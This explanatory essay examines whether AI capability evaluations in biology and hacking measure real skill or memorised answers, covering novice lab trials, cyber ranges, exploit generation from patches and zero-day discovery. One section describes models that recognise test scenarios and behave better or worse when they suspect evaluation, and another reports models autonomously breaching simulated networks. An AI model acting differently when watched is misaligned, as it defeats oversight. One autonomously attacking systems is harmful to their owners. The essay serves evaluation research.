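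The lines are uncertain, though. OpenAI set them partly from a survey of 14 outside experts and says this was difficult. It also tested a helpful-only version on three of the four, so refusal is an unlikely explanation for those three.

In an older test that OpenAI is now retiring, the model received five candidate molecules for each target. Exactly one worked, but the instructions did not give the number. Some early versions of the model found it out anyway because the testers had left the phrase "single_true" in the name of a setting, so the test leaked part of the answer even though the measurements were unpublished. Astra then scored 0.0%. If the score counts targets solved, picking one candidate at random would have given about 20%, so the zero probably reflects how the model approached the task as well as what it knew.

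### Do models help novices in the laboratory?

Even if a chatbot scores very well on unpublished questions, that doesn't show that a novice using it can do the laboratory work. The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that imitate the steps of making a virus, using a harmless one. The study randomly gave 77 of them both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

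Four people with the models (5.2%) finished the three main tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). The model group did better at growing cells, 68.8% to 55.3%, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

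The low success rates made this a weak test. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish the main tasks. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If someone thought beforehand that such a doubling was as likely as no effect, learning only that the trial found no significant difference should lower their belief in the doubling from 50% to about 40%.

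In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a new analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks. It looked at a task that starts with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list. The original study counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that participants lacked manual skill. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, and the 12 successes are 41% of that group, compared with 21% of the 56.

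So bad advice from the models caused part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. SecureBio's work depends on people taking the risk seriously, but the notebooks are fairly strong evidence.

The two analyses also fit the distinction between recall and new problems. The models seem to have helped most with growing cells, a standard procedure that many web pages describe. They did badly at choosing from a list of DNA sequences that the organisers had compiled for the study, and no published page gave the answer. One trial can't establish that this distinction explains the results, because the tasks also differed in many other ways.

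Developers have run smaller trials of their own. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* found such a trial at only one of seven companies, Anthropic, which had given groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without Claude. Such a trial tests planning, not laboratory work. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, average scores in a virology trial reported in April 2026 were 0.27 without a model and up to 0.68 with Mythos Preview. People using Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. If a single critical error is enough to ruin the work, people with much better scores may still fail.

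### Do these tests predict real harm?

Hong and colleagues think that question-and-answer tests may overstate the danger from novices. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice may not know which details matter, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong. The biosecurity researcher Stephen Turner has reviewed this gap between test results and real-world risk at length, and introduces the review in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026).

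Anthropic's testing of Mythos 5.1 supports this. The model tended to present optimistic plans and play down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. People who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

By contrast, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. They write for SecureBio and have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the novices grew cells even without a model, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be much harder.

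We may also need to worry about trained scientists rather than novices. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases of worrying biology research that Anthropic found among Claude's users, all involving scientists. Trained scientists can ask precise questions and spot mistakes, so for them a test like the VCT is probably a better guide than a trial with undergraduates. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* says its model can now outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

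Both sides have a point, because they are mostly talking about different users. There is strong evidence that models can give expert-level answers to unpublished laboratory questions, but only weak evidence that a novice could turn those answers into a working weapon, and most of that weaker evidence comes from models more than a year old. None of these tests measures how many people want to cause harm, and Hong and colleagues left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The scores can justify safeguards, but nobody can calculate the probability of an attack from them.

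### Unpublished tasks for claims about autonomy

Some claims of danger concern what a model could do without a person directing it, such as carrying out AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models for such abilities, gives them software and research tasks, most of which it keeps unpublished. It times skilled people on the same tasks and estimates how long a task can take them before the model's success rate falls to 50%. If the model recalled solutions, that estimate would be too high. The UK AI Security Institute used competition mathematics to measure what GPT-6 Astra could solve without writing out its reasoning. Its estimate was 30.9 minutes of human work, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it warned that contamination might have inflated the figure. METR's tasks are better protected, although a developer can still train a model on similar ones. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded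 that Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers at AI research, and said METR's testing was consistent with this.

### Scenarios that look like tests

Testers also invent scenarios to see whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance. A model can't have trained on a newly written scenario, but it may still recognise the scenario as artificial, much as Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) points out that this can bias the results in either direction. A model may attack a website it thinks is simulated because nobody would get hurt, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is. It may also behave better than usual if it thinks somebody is testing its conduct. Most of the models in that study considered, in a majority of their runs, whether services such as GitHub were simulated.

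In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the most obviously dangerous situations may also look most like tests. Experiments that add or remove this suspicion in a model's written reasoning give better evidence of cause, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites mixed results from them. One found that the change affected how often models took covert actions, while another found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

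More realistic details may not stop a model from suspecting that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes jobs that models probably don't do yet. A model given such a job has good reason to doubt that the job is real. The institute therefore compares its scenarios with records of its staff's ordinary work with Claude Code, to see how easily a model can tell them apart.

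## What have newly built hacking tests shown?

Hacking tests leak easily because people in the field publish much of their work. Many tests reuse problems from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Players often post write-ups afterwards. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes how these explain the weakness, the tools, the dead ends and the steps that led to the flag. Other tests use real flaws from public databases, which give each flaw a number, a description and often a link to the fix.

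A model may even memorise the flags. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes a model that wrote out a whole break-in in a single reply without ever touching the system. It made up the system's responses and finished with a flag from its training data. Testers can prevent this by generating a new flag for each run, but a model that remembers the write-up will still know how to reach the new one.

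Some researchers deliberately train models on write-ups. Qwen3-32B, a model with downloadable weights, gained 13.1 points across three contest benchmarks this way, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*. Part of the gain is probably real skill, since write-ups show how players recover from mistakes, but some may come from practice on similar problems, because new contest problems often resemble old ones.

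Developers can filter test material out of their training data. *MiST* (2026), which describes a model trained for security work, reports removing about 3.8% of the candidate training examples. One of the filters looks for runs of 13 tokens that also appear in a test, so it would miss reworded write-ups.

### What counts as new

Live hacking contests release new problems on the day. GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the hardest contests of 2025, one place behind the team ranked third in the world. But contest problems don't stay new for long. Cybench, a popular benchmark, used problems from 2022 to 2024 contests to avoid overlap with training data. By late 2026, those problems are too old to serve that purpose.

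Testers who use real flaws can split them by date. *JavaVulBench* (2026) does this separately for each model, labeling the older flaws "risky" and the newer ones "clean". *PentestEval* (2025) makes a similar split, but its newer group also includes flaws that never received a public number. Those may be easier or harder than the rest for reasons unrelated to memory.

Testers can also build a new network for a model to attack, or have the model search real software for a flaw that nobody knew about. Neither test has a published solution, although the model will usually know a great deal about the software involved.

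### A network with no planted way in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used to adapt public contest problems for its tests. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring real organisations use. So the institute began to build its own simulated networks, or cyber ranges.

One of these tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps.

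AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber agency, reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier networks, which had a weak path for models to find, Zero Energy follows many recommended security practices, and nobody deliberately left a way in.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
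|---|---|---|
| Results published | April 2026 | December 2026 |
| Planted route | Yes | No |
| Security of the network | Weak | Much stronger |
| Active defenders | None | None |
| Successful runs | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), a typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

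Recall of a solution is a very poor explanation for this, because the builders did not know of a way in, so nobody could have written one up. The models must have relied on a lot of stored knowledge about common software and standard attack methods, as a human professional would. But AISI also saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its networks before.

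GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which implies a true success rate there of at least about 74%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The results are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 23 successful runs attacked the same network. If that network has an unusual weakness, every successful run may have depended on it.

This worry is not just theoretical, because an error in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same extra access and still failed, so the access was probably not enough by itself for a model to succeed. Only runs on a corrected network can show whether the models needed it. The figure for GPT-6 Astra also leaves out unfinished runs, which would make the model look better than it is if it was struggling in them.

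AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly warns that the result doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company's network.

The change since April looks enormous, but comparing results from the two networks gives only a rough measure of it because AISI tested models from different companies on them. GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models are easier to compare because they attacked the same network. AISI says it expects to test other companies' models on that network, so Claude's absence from the results doesn't suggest that it would fail.

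AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". AISI spent five months building the network, and the models solved it the first time they were tested on it. AISI's other early network, a simulated industrial control system, went unsolved only a little longer. Mythos Preview failed to solve it in April, and a later version succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder.

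### Flaws with a published repair

Attackers can do a lot of damage without discovering new flaws. When a company publishes a patch for a flaw in its software, anyone can study the patch to work out what was wrong, then attack people who haven't installed it. Security researchers call such a flaw an N-day, as opposed to a zero-day, which the software's makers don't know about.

In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's models could turn patches into exploits, meaning programs that use a flaw to attack a system. They used 21 flaws in the core of Windows and 18 in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Each model received the patch and other information an attacker could get, but no internet access. It had three attempts at each flaw, with the safeguards off.

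On Windows, Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 flaws and, for eight of them, built exploits that took full control of the machine. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 15 but built no complete exploit. On Firefox, Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws and built eight working exploits, while Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and built two. The gap between triggering a flaw and exploiting it matters because Anthropic's main concern about Mythos Preview was its ability to carry out an attack from end to end, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

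All the Windows flaws dated from January and February 2026, after the training cutoffs of every model in the test. The models could not have recalled exploits for these flaws, so Mythos Preview's lead must have another source, which might be better general ability or more practice on older flaws of the same kind. Mozilla shipped the patches for the Firefox flaws in February and March, but Xiao and colleagues do not say that those flaws also came after every model's cutoff.

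The study does not compare scores on flaws from before and after the cutoffs, so it can't show how much memory would have helped. Its test is closer to reading comprehension, because the patch supplies a large part of the answer and the model has to understand it and work out the rest. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw but no less realistic, since real attackers have the patch too.

The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 to produce, or just under $2,000 each. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit within an hour and all eight within about 12 hours. A 2020 analysis of N-days by the security company Mandiant found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

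Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person could turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon "with no specialized expertise". The speed and cost are well supported, but the claim about expertise is doubtful because specialists built the harness and prepared the files, and no novice took part. In the biology trial, novices with chatbots did no better overall than novices without them, which is a reason to test this claim directly. The Firefox exploits also attacked one component by itself, without the other defences of a full browser. The team acknowledges that a real attacker still has to find targets, reach them and avoid detection.

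OpenAI ran a similar test with older and newer flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that "due to contamination concerns" the company then assembled 20 more recently publicized serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 39.0% on those, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which treats the gap as a measure of how much the age of the flaws matters.

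Memory may explain some of the 61-point gap, but the newer flaws could also be harder, and testing only 20 flaws leaves a margin of error of around 20 points either way. OpenAI reports that Astra exploited far more of the new flaws than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while writing much less text. So Astra is clearly the more skilled of the two, however one interprets the 100%.

### Flaws that nobody knew about

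During the V8 test, Astra also found and used two flaws that were not part of the test and that the software's maintainers did not know about, so no answer key could have contained them. OpenAI says it is reporting both to the maintainers, who can check them. In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and an operating system and built complete attacks on both.

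Reports of this kind became more common in 2026. In April, Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*). AISI used several companies' models to test a trial copy of its own research platform for two weeks. Staff working with the models found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This discovery was smaller than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but AISI had no model to sell and could confirm the problem itself.

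An earlier Anthropic study gives a fuller account than a list of discoveries, because it also shows how often the models found nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each examined 2,849 recent smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. None of the contracts had known flaws, and both models found two new flaws. In simulation, the exploits earned $3,694, slightly more than the $3,476 it cost to run GPT-5. The models found nothing in more than 99.9% of the contracts, but nobody knows how many of those had a flaw to find.

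Testers can plant flaws themselves to find out what a model misses. In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' automated systems searched widely used open-source programs in which the organisers had hidden flaws. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

A model that remembers a program's original code may notice where a flaw has been planted, and would then find it partly by recall. This is especially a problem with famous programs. Planted flaws may also be more obvious than those that survive years of review by experienced programmers.

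The consultancy Booz Allen found that models scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, but all nine leading models scored zero on a genuine, unseen flaw in a large software library, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. The comparison uses only one flaw of each kind, and other models have found plenty of real flaws. Still, it is good evidence that a high score on planted flaws can badly overstate how well a model will do on real code.

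The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that, in its tests, the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. OpenAI, however, describes the browser and operating system that Astra broke into as hardened. The two companies may use the word differently, or their testers may have spent different amounts of time and money.

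### Taking the hacking material out

The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This provided a partial test of how much the model's hacking performance relied on memory rather than skill. Its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

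It is tempting to conclude that hacking material accounts for 9.5 points and general ability for the other 48 that the new model gained. But the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. By the same algebra as for old and new mathematics questions, a model that can solve 81% by skill and also remembers a fraction m of the answers scores

0.81 + 0.19 × m

which equals 0.905 when m is one half. The small fall is therefore compatible with the fuller version having memorised the answers to half of the test. It is equally compatible with no memorised answers at all, if the material taught the model some useful skills.

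Removing documents can't distinguish these possibilities, because the same documents contain both answers and lessons. The filter will also have missed some material, particularly in ordinary programming discussions. K3.1 Pro may differ from its predecessor in many other ways, so the rise from 33% doesn't isolate the effect of any one change.

The result makes it unlikely that the model's hacking ability is mainly recall of attack material. When O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology out of the training data for much smaller models, the models' scores on hazardous biology fell to chance. Hacking seems harder to remove because so much of it is programming, which developers want their models to be good at. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so someone could also train it on the missing material.

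### Do attackers need new flaws?

The Zero Energy and zero-day results support the previous section's stronger claim, that models can solve hazardous problems nobody has written up. The N-day results support a slightly weaker version, in which the model gets a large hint. Much of the harm so far has not required models to solve such problems, with or without a hint.

The UK's NCSC said in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers used automated hacking tools with cheap open models, or with commercial models accessed through illicit resellers. A test of only old, public flaws would be a reasonable guide to this danger. Models have trained on write-ups of those flaws, but the attackers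 benefit from that training too.

*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, earlier that month, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Software makers were repairing flaws at record speed, and the Linux project alone fixed more than a thousand in one month. Defenders may be benefiting first. Epoch AI describes sceptics who make a similar point about Mythos Preview. They note that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its release caused no catastrophe. This is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions but weak evidence about hacking ability, because the released model had safeguards and attackers take time to adopt new tools.

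Safeguards strongly affect what ordinary users can do. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to get around cyber restrictions, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards matter less if somebody steals a model, or if the model goes beyond its instructions inside the developer's systems, so testing with the safeguards off is the right choice for those cases.

### Networks that nobody was watching

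A company with a security team might notice an attack and stop it. Neither AISI's April tests nor Zero Energy had active defenders, and AISI's tests did not penalize models for setting off alarms. A model can therefore succeed every time in such a test and still be easy for a security team to catch.

Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and each step has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who shuts the attacker out. A model that never makes a technical mistake would finish 19% of its attacks (0.95³²). If the chance of an alert were 1% per step, it would finish 72%. Repeating the attack would help less than the low price suggests, because defenders would be on guard after the first alert.

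In Irregular's network attack exercises, Astra's average success was 100%, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its exercises on finding and exploiting flaws, Astra averaged 100% and Sol 85%. Their scores for evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, were nearly the same, at 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol. Astra was apparently no better than Sol at evasion, even though it beat Zero Energy every time and Sol never did.

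A model that attacks quickly may not need to hide well, especially at night or in a company that ignores its alarms. AISI said in April that it planned to build networks with active monitoring and people or systems that respond during the attack. Zero Energy had the stronger security, but no people or systems that responded, so it remains unknown how often either Astra model would succeed against a competent security team.
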